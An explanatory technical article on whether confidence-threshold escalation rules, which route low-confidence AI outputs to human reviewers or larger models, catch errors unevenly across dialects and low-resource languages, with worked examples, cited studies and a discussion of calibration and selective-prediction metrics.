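# Do confidence-based escalation rules fail unevenly across language varieties?

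## What an escalation rule is and what the worry about dialects says

An escalation rule sends an AI system's output to a human reviewer or a stronger model when the system's confidence in that output is below a set threshold. Confidence is a number meant to measure how likely the output is to be correct. Outputs at or above the threshold go straight into use, usually without being checked.

Companies and researchers use escalation rules because people cannot check everything a model produces. Names for this approach include selective prediction, deferral and confidence gate. It descends from the "reject option" in pattern recognition, which is more than fifty years old. All of these methods depend on low confidence identifying the outputs that are most likely to be wrong. The worry is that confidence identifies errors least reliably in dialects and languages that are rare in the training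 data. Human review would then miss the most errors in the language varieties where errors are most common.

### One request from input to reviewer

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the voice-assistant request "hey siri what's the time" to a decision model, which picks from a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each, without generating text. The list held 59 things a user might want, such as setting an alarm, asking the time or playing music. The model ranked the right answer first with a probability of 0.98, which is its confidence. With a threshold of 0.9, the system handles the request by itself. The model chose the same answer for the Swahili version, "hey siri saa ngapi", with a confidence of 0.52, and for the Javanese version with a confidence of 0.30. The rule sends both requests to a person, although the model's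 answers are correct.

In that example the rule wastes a reviewer's time. The worry about dialects is that the rule will make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong answer without review. This would have happened if the model had, with a confidence of 0.95, mistaken the Swahili request for a request to play music.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, assigned costs to these outcomes for content moderation with large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots). A correct output that passes costs nothing. A wrong output that passes costs the business lost when customers leave, which they estimated. Any output sent to review costs the reviewer's time, but the review avoids the cost of an error only if the output was wrong. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error, then picked the threshold with the lowest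 total cost on examples set aside for this purpose. The threshold is therefore partly a business decision, and it will tend to go down if reviewers become more expensive.

Some rules have no fixed threshold. When reviewers can handle only a certain number of items, the system can rank its outputs by confidence and send the lowest ones, up to that number. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of rule for toxic comments in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*.

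YouTube lets its automated moderation systems act alone only when they are highly confident that a video breaks its policies. Otherwise, a trained human reviewer evaluates the flagged video. Social scientists use models to label posts or speeches for things like stance or hate speech, and can use the confidence scores to choose which labels to check by hand. Some systems have a small, cheap model answer every query first and pass those it answers with low confidence to a larger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines this design in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu.

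The escalation rule is often separate software from the model. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a different system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes newer systems that cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier ones covered around 80 languages. People still make the most complex and high-impact decisions.

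### Confidence, calibration, ranking and coverage

Confidence can come from the probability that a model assigns to its answer, as in the voice-assistant example, from a percentage that the model writes in its response, or from how often the model gives the same answer across several runs. Any of these measures can be good or bad in different ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8 and about 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident.

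Ranking is how well confidence places correct answers above wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. Imagine a system that is wrong half the time and gives all its correct answers a confidence of 0.99 and all its wrong ones 0.97. These numbers are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is correct, but they rank the answers perfectly. A threshold of 0.98 would escalate every error and nothing else, while a threshold of 0.9 would escalate nothing. The operator would need examples with known answers to know which threshold to use.

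Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, describes the reverse case, a model that is right on 30% of questions and reports 30% confidence on every one. Its calibration is nearly perfect, but its ranking is no better than chance. Because every answer has the same confidence, the operator can only escalate everything or nothing. Escalation requires good ranking, and good calibration makes the threshold easier to set.

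Coverage is the share of outputs that the system handles without escalation. If 1,000 requests come in and 300 go to reviewers, coverage is 70%. When coverage is low in one language, its speakers wait longer and reviewers have more work. But low coverage can also be appropriate, since a system should escalate more in a language where it is less accurate.

### Varieties, dialects and the shortage of written dialect

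A language variety is any form of language shared by a group of speakers, whether a dialect, a regional language or a standard language. The standard variety is the form used in schools, government and most published text. Linguists regard standard and non-standard varieties as equally complete and rule-governed, so a dialect sentence is not a standard sentence with mistakes in it, even if software treats it as one.

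A dialect is traditionally the variety of a language spoken in a region. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, to include national varieties such as Australian English and the varieties of social groups. There is no sharp line between a dialect and a language, and some dialects differ much more than others. In one of the paper's examples, "My name is Pushpak" is *Maza nav Pushpak ahe* in standard Marathi and *maa naav Pushpak haay* in the Samvedi dialect, with the same word order and somewhat different words. In another, the Aomori and Okinawan dialects of Japanese are so different that their speakers may not understand each other.

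Dialects are scarce in training data mainly because people mostly speak them and write in another variety. Linguists call this diglossia, the use of one variety for formal and written purposes and another for everyday talk. Arabic is the classic case. According to *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, most Arabic speakers understand Modern Standard Arabic, the form used for official communication and publication, but prefer their local dialect for daily use. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, lists Swiss German, Haitian Creole and Tamil as similar cases. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) makes the same point about most Indian languages, whose spoken style differs significantly from the formal style that supplies most training text.

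When people do write in dialect, they often have no agreed spelling. *Saar-Voice* (2026), which describes a collection of recordings in one of the dialects of the Saarland in Germany, reports that these dialects have no official spelling conventions. It also cites a survey in which 65% of the participating speakers of German dialects opposed introducing a standard spelling. One spoken word can therefore be spelled in several ways, and each spelling is rarer than the word itself.

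When developers filter web text for quality, they then lose some of the little dialect text that exists. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of mainly English training text for African American Language, a variety that many Black Americans speak. In one widely used collection, they found it in 0.007% of documents. The true share may be even lower, because the count came from an automatic classifier. When native speakers read a sample of the texts the classifier had picked out from one collection, they found features of the variety in fewer than half. The researchers also tested 16 automated filters of the kind developers use to clean such collections, and most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language.

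A collection of Somali text shows how these causes can combine. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that language-identification software found no documents in Maay Maay, a variety of Somali, among 1,077,804 web documents. The paper suggests that Maay Maay is mainly oral, that earlier filters had removed non-standard forms, and that the software may have failed to recognise some of the remaining text.

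Test data for dialects is also scarce. Joshi and colleagues point out that the standard English benchmarks are mostly in Standard American English. A developer who tunes a threshold on such data won't find out if the rule works badly on other varieties.

### The worry as three claims

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) warn in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* that if the scores are badly calibrated, the labels left to the machine could be the ones that most need human review. They discuss social-science labels in general, with the dialect features of Indian English as one example. For dialects and other varieties with little training data, the worry contains three claims.

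- The accuracy claim: the system errs more often on the variety with little training data than on the standard variety.
- The confidence claim: the system's confidence does not fall to match, or does not single out the errors.
- The review claim: as a result, a smaller share of the errors on that variety reaches a person, or more errors remain after review.

Each of these claims can be true without the others, even though the shortage of data looks like a common cause, and a test of one is weak evidence about the rest.

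An escalation rule can catch nearly all of a system's errors even if the system is less accurate on dialect requests. Suppose the system is right on 90% of standard requests and 70% of dialect requests, its confidence is correspondingly lower on dialect requests, and its wrong answers get the lowest confidence scores. The rule then escalates a larger share of the dialect requests, and reviewers see nearly all of the errors. The real disadvantage for dialect speakers is a longer wait for an answer.

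The confidence claim is the least obvious of the three, because a dialect could affect confidence in either direction. A dialect sentence may share most of its words with the standard variety. A model trained almost entirely on the standard might process the sentence as ordinary text and misread only the few words that differ, with little in the input to lower its confidence. But unusual spellings and rare words might also make the whole input look unfamiliar and lower confidence even when the answer is right, as happened with the Javanese request. Which effect is larger for a given model and variety can only be determined by measurement.

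Confidence can also fail unevenly when accuracy is equal. A system might get one request in ten wrong in both varieties, but assign a confidence of 0.6 to its standard-variety errors and 0.95 to its dialect errors. With a threshold of 0.9, reviewers see all the standard-variety errors and none of the dialect errors. Overall figures can hide this fault when dialect is a small part of the data. For example, a system might give 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 900 to standard requests and 100 to dialect requests. If 738 of the standard answers and 62 of the dialect answers are correct, overall accuracy is 80% and calibration looks perfect, although only 62% of the dialect answers are correct.

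Poorly calibrated confidence does not always lead to missed errors. A system that reports 0.7 confidence on dialect answers that are right half the time is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.9 still sends all of them to a person. Well-calibrated confidence can also leave more errors unreviewed in a dialect. Suppose a system gives every standard answer a confidence of 0.99 and every dialect answer 0.91, and both figures are accurate. All the answers pass a threshold of 0.9, so unreviewed errors make up 1% of the standard answers and 9% of the dialect answers. More dialect errors can also remain for reasons unrelated to the model, such as reviewers being unable to read the dialect. To show that the rule misses more errors in some variety, a study therefore has to apply the threshold and count the missed errors, because worse calibration alone does not establish this.

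### A person or a stronger model

The same escalation rule can send an output to a person or to a stronger model, but the two cases are different. When outputs go to a person, we first need to establish whether the rule sends that person the errors at all. Studies often assume that the person then corrects them, as Kivlichan and colleagues do to keep their analysis simple. For dialects, that assumption needs to be tested separately.

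Escalating an error to a stronger model helps only if that model corrects it. Hossen and colleagues explain that the method assumes low confidence marks errors the larger model can correct, and that the larger model can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If both models make the same mistakes, escalation does not help, a failure that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to decision models, calls correlated errors. There is some reason to expect this with dialects, because the larger model may well have learned from web text with the same gaps as the first model's.

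Some designs escalate from a base model to a large model and then to a human expert, as *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) proposes. In such a chain, a dialect error reaches the expert only if both models have low confidence.

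## How one threshold can protect two varieties unequally

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests in a standard variety and 1,000 in a dialect, and its escalation rule sends every answer with a confidence below 0.8 to a reviewer. The system makes 100 errors on the standard requests. The rule escalates 150 of those answers, including 70 of the errors. Nobody checks the other 850 answers, 30 of which are wrong.

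Three rates describe how well the rule did:

- The capture rate is the share of the system's errors that the rule escalates: 70 out of 100, or 70%.
- The residual error rate is the share of errors among the answers that the rule did not escalate: 30 out of 850, or 3.5%.
- The review yield is the share of escalated answers that were in fact wrong: 70 out of 150, or 47%.

The system makes 250 errors on the dialect requests, and how many of them reach a reviewer depends on the confidence it assigns to its answers. In case A, confidence falls along with accuracy, and the rule escalates 400 answers, 190 of them wrong. In case B, the system is overconfident, so the rule escalates only 150 dialect answers, the same number as for the standard variety, and 60 of them are wrong. In case C, the system gives every dialect answer a confidence of 0.75, which is perfectly calibrated because 75% of the answers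 are right.

| | Escalated | Errors escalated | Errors left | Capture rate | Residual error rate | Review yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard variety | 150 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Dialect, case A | 400 | 190 | 60 | 76% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Dialect, case B | 150 | 60 | 190 | 24% | 22.4% | 40% |
| Dialect, case C | 1,000 | 250 | 0 | 100% | (nothing left unreviewed) | 25% |
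| Dialect, case C with a threshold of 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0% | 25% | (no reviews) |

### Which rate shows the harm

Whether the rule is unfair to dialect speakers in case A depends on which rate is used to judge it. Their capture rate is slightly better than that of standard speakers, 76% against 70%, but their residual error rate is almost three times as high. The system makes two and a half times as many errors on the dialect, so the rule catches a larger share of them and still misses more. To lower the dialect's residual error rate to 3.5% with the same 400 reviews, the rule would have to capture 229 of the 250 errors, or 92%. Dialect speakers also wait more often for answers that were already correct, because the rule sends 28% of correct dialect answers to a reviewer, compared with 9% of correct standard ones.

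The results of the voice-assistant test by Yao and colleagues were close to case A. With a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's decision model gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests without review and got 5.1% of those wrong. It handled only 27% of the Javanese requests without review and got 8.1% of those wrong. The residual error rate was therefore higher in Javanese, but so few Javanese requests skipped review that unreviewed errors made up about 2.2% of all Javanese requests, compared with 3.0% of all English ones. The model's accuracy in English was 78%, so the capture rate was about 86%. In a smaller run on 150 other requests, its accuracy in Javanese was 64%. If it was similar in the main test, the capture rate in Javanese was about 94%.

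Review yield is a poor warning sign. In case A it is almost the same for both varieties. In case B it is 47% for the standard variety and 40% for the other, a small drop given that the other variety's residual error rate is more than six times as high. Yield is also the only one of these rates that an operator can calculate from the reviewers' decisions. To estimate the capture rate or the residual error rate, someone has to check a sample of the answers that the rule let through.

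Coverage can also mislead. In case B, the rule looks even-handed because it handles 85% of the requests in both varieties. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, prove that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold only if the confidence scores have the same distribution in each group. If accuracy is 90% in the standard variety and 75% in the dialect, identical distributions mean that the scores are too high for the dialect, too low for the standard variety, or both. A system with unequal accuracy can therefore have equal coverage at every threshold only if it is badly calibrated for at least one variety.

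Case B is also the only one of the three that requires bad calibration. The system gives 850 dialect answers a confidence of 0.8 or more, but 660 of them (77.6%) are right, so its average confidence on these answers must be too high. In case A, the unreviewed dialect answers are 90% correct and the escalated ones 52.5% correct, and confidence scores could match both figures exactly.

### Perfect calibration with no protection

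Case C has the same fault as Grimbly's model, which reports 30% confidence on every question. A threshold of 0.7 lets all 250 errors through without review, while at a threshold of 0.8 reviewers spend three quarters of their time on correct answers.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a real rule with a perfect one that sends all errors to review before any correct answer. If a system's accuracy is *a* and its coverage is *c*, the perfect rule leaves no errors among the unreviewed answers when *c* is at most *a*. Above that point, the accuracy of the unreviewed answers is *a*/*c*. In case B, accuracy is 0.75 and coverage is 0.85, so even a perfect ranking would leave 100 errors among 850 answers, or 11.8%. About half of the 22.4% residual error rate therefore comes from having more errors than reviews, and the rest comes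 from imperfect ranking. In case A, the 400 reviews could cover all 250 errors, so imperfect ranking accounts for the whole 10%. Real systems will not match the perfect rule, partly because some inputs are too ambiguous for anyone to predict the right answer.

Recalibration does little about this part of the problem. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a correction that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the same answers in use at any given coverage. With a fixed threshold, however, lowering all the dialect scores changes the coverage, because more dialect answers go to review. If case B arose because the system's scores are uniformly too high, recalibration or a separate threshold for the dialect could make it resemble case A. If it arose because errors and correct answers have similar scores, the operator can raise the capture rate only by sending many more answers to review.

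Temperature scaling, the most common form of recalibration, clearly improved calibration in their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, but it left the distance to the perfect rule about the same. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance most, because averaging changes the order of the scores. The distance also grew under distribution shift, for example when the researchers distorted the photos more strongly or used tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. A dialect that is rare in the training data is also a distribution shift, so the ranking may be worse for it than for the standard variety, but tests on images can't show by how much.

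### Why a higher threshold can make a group's results worse

An operator who finds too many remaining errors would naturally raise the threshold, which usually helps on average. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that raising it helps some groups much less than others and can even lower the accuracy of a group's unreviewed answers.

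The paper's explanation uses a quantity called the margin, which is the model's confidence in an answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Confidence starts at zero. For a choice between two answers, it is half the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes about 0.69, and 0.95 becomes about 1.47. Confident correct answers are therefore far to the right of zero, confident errors are far to the left, and near toss-ups are around zero.

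A threshold τ escalates every answer with a margin between −τ and τ. What remains is a right tail of correct answers and a left tail of errors. If F(x) is the share of answers with a margin of at most x, the accuracy of the unreviewed answers is

A(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] / [1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)].

Raising the confidence threshold escalates more answers, both correct and incorrect. Accuracy among the remaining answers rises if this removes a larger proportion of the incorrect answers than of the correct ones, and falls if it removes a smaller proportion.

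Jones and colleagues proved a simple result for distributions that are symmetric around their mean and "left-log-concave". The second condition means that, moving left from the mean in equal steps, each step cuts off at least as large a fraction of the remaining tail as the step before. Formally, the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function F is concave up to the mean. The normal distribution meets this condition, as does an even mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread, but a distribution whose tails thin out ever more slowly does not.

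Under these two conditions, raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the unreviewed answers if the model is right at least half the time before any escalation, and never improves it otherwise. When the model is right more than half the time, the centre of its distribution is to the right of zero. The errors beyond −τ are then further from the centre than the correct answers beyond τ, and a tail shrinks proportionally faster the further out it is.

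For a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, 69% of the answers are right without escalation, and 82% of the unreviewed answers are right with a threshold of 1. If the mean is −0.5 instead, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. If the second distribution belongs to a small group and the first to everyone else, overall accuracy rises while the small group's accuracy falls.

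This is partly reassuring for dialects. If a system is right on 75% of dialect requests, well above one half, and its margins are roughly bell-shaped, a higher threshold will reduce the residual error rate. The guarantee fails if the distribution of margins has a long tail of confident errors. Jones and colleagues found two groups where accuracy without escalation was above 50% but the margins were skewed towards confident errors. As they raised the threshold, accuracy in these groups first rose and then fell.

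### Five datasets with misleading cues

The researchers trained standard image and text classifiers on five datasets. In each dataset, some feature of the input usually accompanies the correct label but doesn't determine it. For example, most water birds in the Waterbirds training photos have water behind them, so a model can do well on those photos by using the background. The researchers grouped the inputs by combination of label and feature, then raised the threshold step by step. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy before any escalation.

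| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Smallest group in training | Worst group's accuracy as the threshold rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, in photos | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird, in photos | Background | Water birds on land: 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung, in X-rays | Support device, such as a chest tube | Fluid but no device: 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
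| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a Christian identity | Toxic, with a mention: 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words | Follows, with negation: 1,521 of 206,175 | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy went up on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the worst group was usually blond men, the model was right on fewer than half of that group before any escalation. The more confident it was about a photo in the group, the more likely it was to be wrong. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) calls this an inversion zone, a range of confidence scores in which higher-scoring answers are less accurate than lower-scoring ones. It proves that raising the threshold from any starting point never lowers accuracy if and only if there are no inversion zones. An operator can look for them by sorting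 answers with known outcomes into confidence bands and comparing accuracy between bands. For dialects, the operator has to check each variety separately, because a pooled check on CelebA would have found nothing wrong.

MultiNLI is probably the more typical case. When the rule escalated half of the sentence pairs, accuracy on the unreviewed answers rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next-worst. A developer who checked only whether escalation helps every group would have approved this rule.

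### Comparison with a rule that ignores groups

The worst group starts with more errors, so it would have a higher residual error rate even under a rule that treated everyone alike. To separate this from unequal treatment, Jones and colleagues built a "group-agnostic reference". At each threshold, it lets through as many correct answers and as many errors as the real rule does, but picks them at random from all the correct answers and all the errors. Every group then has the same capture rate, and the same share of each group's correct answers goes to review. The reference can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which answers are wrong. On all five datasets, the real rule did worse than the reference for the worst group. Jones and colleagues got similar results when they instead computed confidence from how much a model's output varies when parts of the network are randomly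 switched off.

In case B of the example at the start of this section, the reference would leave a residual error rate of 18.9% in the dialect and 7.2% in the standard variety. The real rule leaves 22.4% and 3.5%, so it shifts the benefit of review towards the standard variety. In case A, the reference gives the dialect 9.4%, close to the actual 10%, so nearly all of the dialect's disadvantage comes from the system's lower accuracy on the dialect rather than from the rule.

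A rule beats the reference for the worst group only when the scores are quite unusual. Suppose a system is right more than half the time in both varieties, and makes errors on 25% of dialect requests and 10% of standard ones. Jones and colleagues show that near-toss-up answers must be at least two and a half times as common in the dialect, or the rule falls behind the reference as soon as the threshold rises above zero. They also prove that if two groups have margin distributions of the same bell-like shape, with one further to the left, the rule never beats the reference for the group on the left. The rule can therefore favour the standard variety just because the dialect's whole distribution sits a little closer to the errors, even if the system isn't unusually overconfident in the dialect.

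More recent models don't always show the shortfall. Sahoo and colleagues tested three models that classify a photo by comparing it with written descriptions. They measured confidence as the gap between the two highest scores and set a threshold meant to keep about 80% of the photos. On Waterbirds, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the reference in five of six combinations of model and wording (28.1% against 22.7% in one of them). On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, none of the models was clearly worse than the reference in its worst setting. When the researchers pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds, switching between land and water moved the score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type, so confidence depended partly on the background.

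None of these groups is a dialect, but the mathematics still applies because it uses only each group's margin distribution. The size of the effect may not carry over, because Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which earlier work had found models relying on misleading cues, and such cues push a model towards confident wrong answers. An unfamiliar spelling might only make the model unsure, which would look more like case A. In some tasks, however, dialect could be a misleading cue. If annotators had marked harmless posts as toxic more often in a dialect than in the standard variety, a model could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity. Harmless dialect posts would then be a group like the blond men in CelebA.

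### Training for the worst group

Since large differences in accuracy make it hard for a rule to match the reference, Jones and colleagues tried to reduce those differences before any escalation, using group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. Group DRO minimises the highest group loss by giving more weight during training to whichever group currently has it.

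The resulting models had much more similar accuracy across groups. Their margin distributions also became more alike, although the method does not aim for that. Raising the threshold now improved worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, at about the same rate as under the reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Accuracy also dropped in two MultiNLI groups at very high thresholds, where few answers were left. The researchers read the 20 most confident examples from these groups and found that 17 were mislabeled in the dataset. Some "confident errors" may therefore be correct answers to examples that an annotator mislabeled, which could easily happen with dialect text if the annotators don't speak the dialect.

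*CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) tested group DRO directly on languages in speech recognition, training two models on several sets of six languages with each language as a group. Plain group DRO made the worst-performing language worse in 7 of 14 settings, and raised the average error in all of them. The method relies on higher loss meaning worse performance, but in these models the loss also grows with the length of a recording. Spanish had many long recordings and received a large weight, even though it was among the languages the models transcribed best. The researchers then compared languages on batches of equal total length and kept any one language from dominating the weights. With these changes, the worst-performing language improved in every setting. The largest gain was for Cantonese, where the share of wrong characters fell from 97.2% to 51.4%. The study measured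 transcription errors without an escalation rule, so it is still unknown whether this training also evens out capture rates between languages.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but not for the requests the system handles later. For a recording in Cantonese or Spanish, the label usually comes with the dataset. Dialect labels are much harder to get, because text collections often record only the language, and automatic labelling can miss a variety entirely, as may have happened with Maay Maay.

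## What to measure for each variety, and on how many examples

To test an escalation rule, a team needs a sample of requests in each variety and, for each request, the system's answer, its confidence and whether the answer was right. The team can compute many measures from these data, and they test different ways the rule could fail unevenly across varieties. Several change with accuracy or sample size, so they can show a gap between two varieties even when confidence works equally well in both.

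| Measure | What it tests | What else changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The accuracy claim | Difficulty of the test items |
| ECE | The confidence claim: does confidence fall to match accuracy? | Sample size, choice of bins |
| AUROC | The confidence claim: does low confidence single out the errors? | Difficulty of the test items |
| Brier score | Both parts of the confidence claim at once | Accuracy |
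| AURC | The review claim, averaged over all thresholds | Accuracy |
| Capture rate and residual error rate | The review claim, at one threshold | Choice of threshold; for the residual rate, also accuracy |

### Rates at the threshold in use

The review claim is about errors that reach users, so any comparison should start with the capture rate and the residual error rate at the current threshold. The other measures average over confidence levels, or over thresholds the operator doesn't use, so they can match in two varieties that the rule treats differently. Yao and colleagues found this in gpt-6-luna. Its ECE in each of 50 languages was within 1.8 percentage points of the English figure, and they detected no difference with a test precise to about 3.6 points. But coverage in the same languages was up to 32 points lower than in English.

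The error rate at an application's threshold is informative for judging that application, but comparing methods in general calls for a measure that covers every threshold (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). The threshold may be unknown in advance or change over time (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*). In either case, an operator can report both rates at a few plausible thresholds.

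### ECE and the Brier score

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts the answers into M bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|, summed over the bins m = 1 to M.

N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence is off by five percentage points on average. Equal-width bins divide the scale evenly, for example at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. But if a system gives most of its answers a confidence above 0.9, equal-width bins put nearly all the answers together and leave the rest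 of the scale almost empty.

Average confidence minus accuracy is worth reporting next to ECE, because ECE doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. If 70% of a system's dialect answers are right, ECE is 0.1 whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.8 on all of them. At 0.6, the system sends too many answers to review, and at 0.8, it lets too many errors through.

The average can also hide a large gap in one part of the confidence scale. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict disease, computed expected calibration error (ECE) for 1,248 group-level results. The mean ECE was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-mass bins, but the gap in the worst bin averaged 0.341. For an escalation rule, the bins just above the threshold matter most, because errors there pass without review. But a single bin may hold only a few dialect answers, so its gap is much noisier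 than the average.

The Brier score uses no bins:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which half the answers were right. A constant score of 0.5, which has the same fault as case C, had an ECE of 0.00, an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.25. A score based on the difficulty of each question had almost the same ECE (0.01) but a better AUROC (0.83) and Brier score (0.17).

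The Brier score catches a useless constant confidence score that ECE misses, but it is hard to interpret across varieties. Petersen and colleagues advise against using it to measure either calibration or ranking alone because it combines the two. It also depends on accuracy. If a system's accuracy is *a* and it gives every answer a confidence of *a*, its Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.19 at 75%. A worse Brier score on a dialect may show only that the system makes more errors there.

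### Why a small dialect sample looks badly calibrated

ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance differences between accuracy and confidence don't cancel out. Suppose a system's confidence is always close to 0.75 and it is right 75% of the time at every confidence level. If the evaluator splits 100 answers into ten equal-mass bins, each bin holds ten answers, and accuracy in a bin will often be 60% or 90% by luck. The ECE will be about 0.11 with 100 answers and about 0.01 with 10,000, although the true calibration error is zero in both cases. A team with 10,000 standard requests and 100 dialect requests would therefore find about ten times as much calibration error in the dialect through chance alone.

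For a bin with *n* answers and a true accuracy of *a*, the gap expected by chance is about 0.8 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*). A sample 100 times as large makes this gap ten times smaller.

Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*. They trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions, using a dataset with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Several calibration measures suggested that the network's confidence was less reliable for dark-skinned patients. The difference disappeared when they reduced the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one.

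A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so that result alone did not prove the gap was false. The researchers therefore simulated predictions whose true calibration they knew. ECE rose as the sample shrank even when calibration was perfect, and the effect was strongest for well-calibrated predictions. A small dialect sample is therefore most misleading when checking a fix, because recalibration produces well-calibrated scores.

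The simplest correction is to compare ECE at equal sample sizes. The evaluator draws many random subsets of the standard-variety sample, each as large as the dialect sample, and averages their ECEs. This removes most of the false gap between varieties, but not all of it if accuracy differs, because sampling noise adds more to ECE when accuracy is closer to 50%. With 500 answers per variety and ten equal-mass bins, a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of about 0.034 at 90% accuracy and 0.049 at 75%.

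Debiased estimators subtract the gap that chance would produce. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, adopted one from weather forecasting that works with squared gaps. In each bin it replaces the squared gap with

(accₘ − confₘ)² − accₘ(1 − accₘ) / (nₘ − 1).

In the example with 100 answers, the squared gap and the correction both average about 0.019 per bin, so they cancel. ECE uses absolute gaps, and Kumar and colleagues offer an approximate correction for these. It treats the observed accuracy in each bin as the true one, redraws accuracies around it from a normal distribution, and subtracts the average amount by which the redrawn ECE exceeds the measured one. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier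 probability calibration metrics* (2025), debiased values can be slightly negative, and tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

Too few bins have the opposite effect and make the calibration error look too small. If a system is overconfident on half the answers in a bin and underconfident on the other half, the two gaps cancel. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier and measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

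Roelofs and colleagues propose adding equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. In their simulations, this method had less bias for badly calibrated models, and the debiased estimator had less for perfectly calibrated ones. Equal-mass bins were more accurate than equal-width bins throughout. Petersen and colleagues combined the two methods and reduced the bias further. But the search for the number of bins assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. In a dialect with an inversion zone, like the one for blond men in CelebA, the search would stop at very few bins and could hide the fault, so the separate check for inversion zones is still necessary.

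### AUROC, and what AURC adds

AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of correct answers × number of wrong answers)

Petersen and colleagues chose AUROC for comparing groups because it has no sample-size bias and hardly depends on the share of correct answers. For example, discarding half the correct answers at random leaves AUROC about the same. AUROC can still be lower in a dialect because the questions are harder, so the comparison also has to account for difficulty.

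The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the residual error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and computes

AURC = (1 / N) × Σ r(k), summed over k = 1 to N,

where r(k) is the error rate among the *k* most confident answers. Lower is better, but AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. A random order gives an AURC equal to the overall error rate. Even a perfect ranking has to let errors through once coverage exceeds accuracy, and in a large sample its AURC is 1 − *a* + *a* ln *a*. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) proposed subtracting this best possible value, and the result is called excess-AURC.

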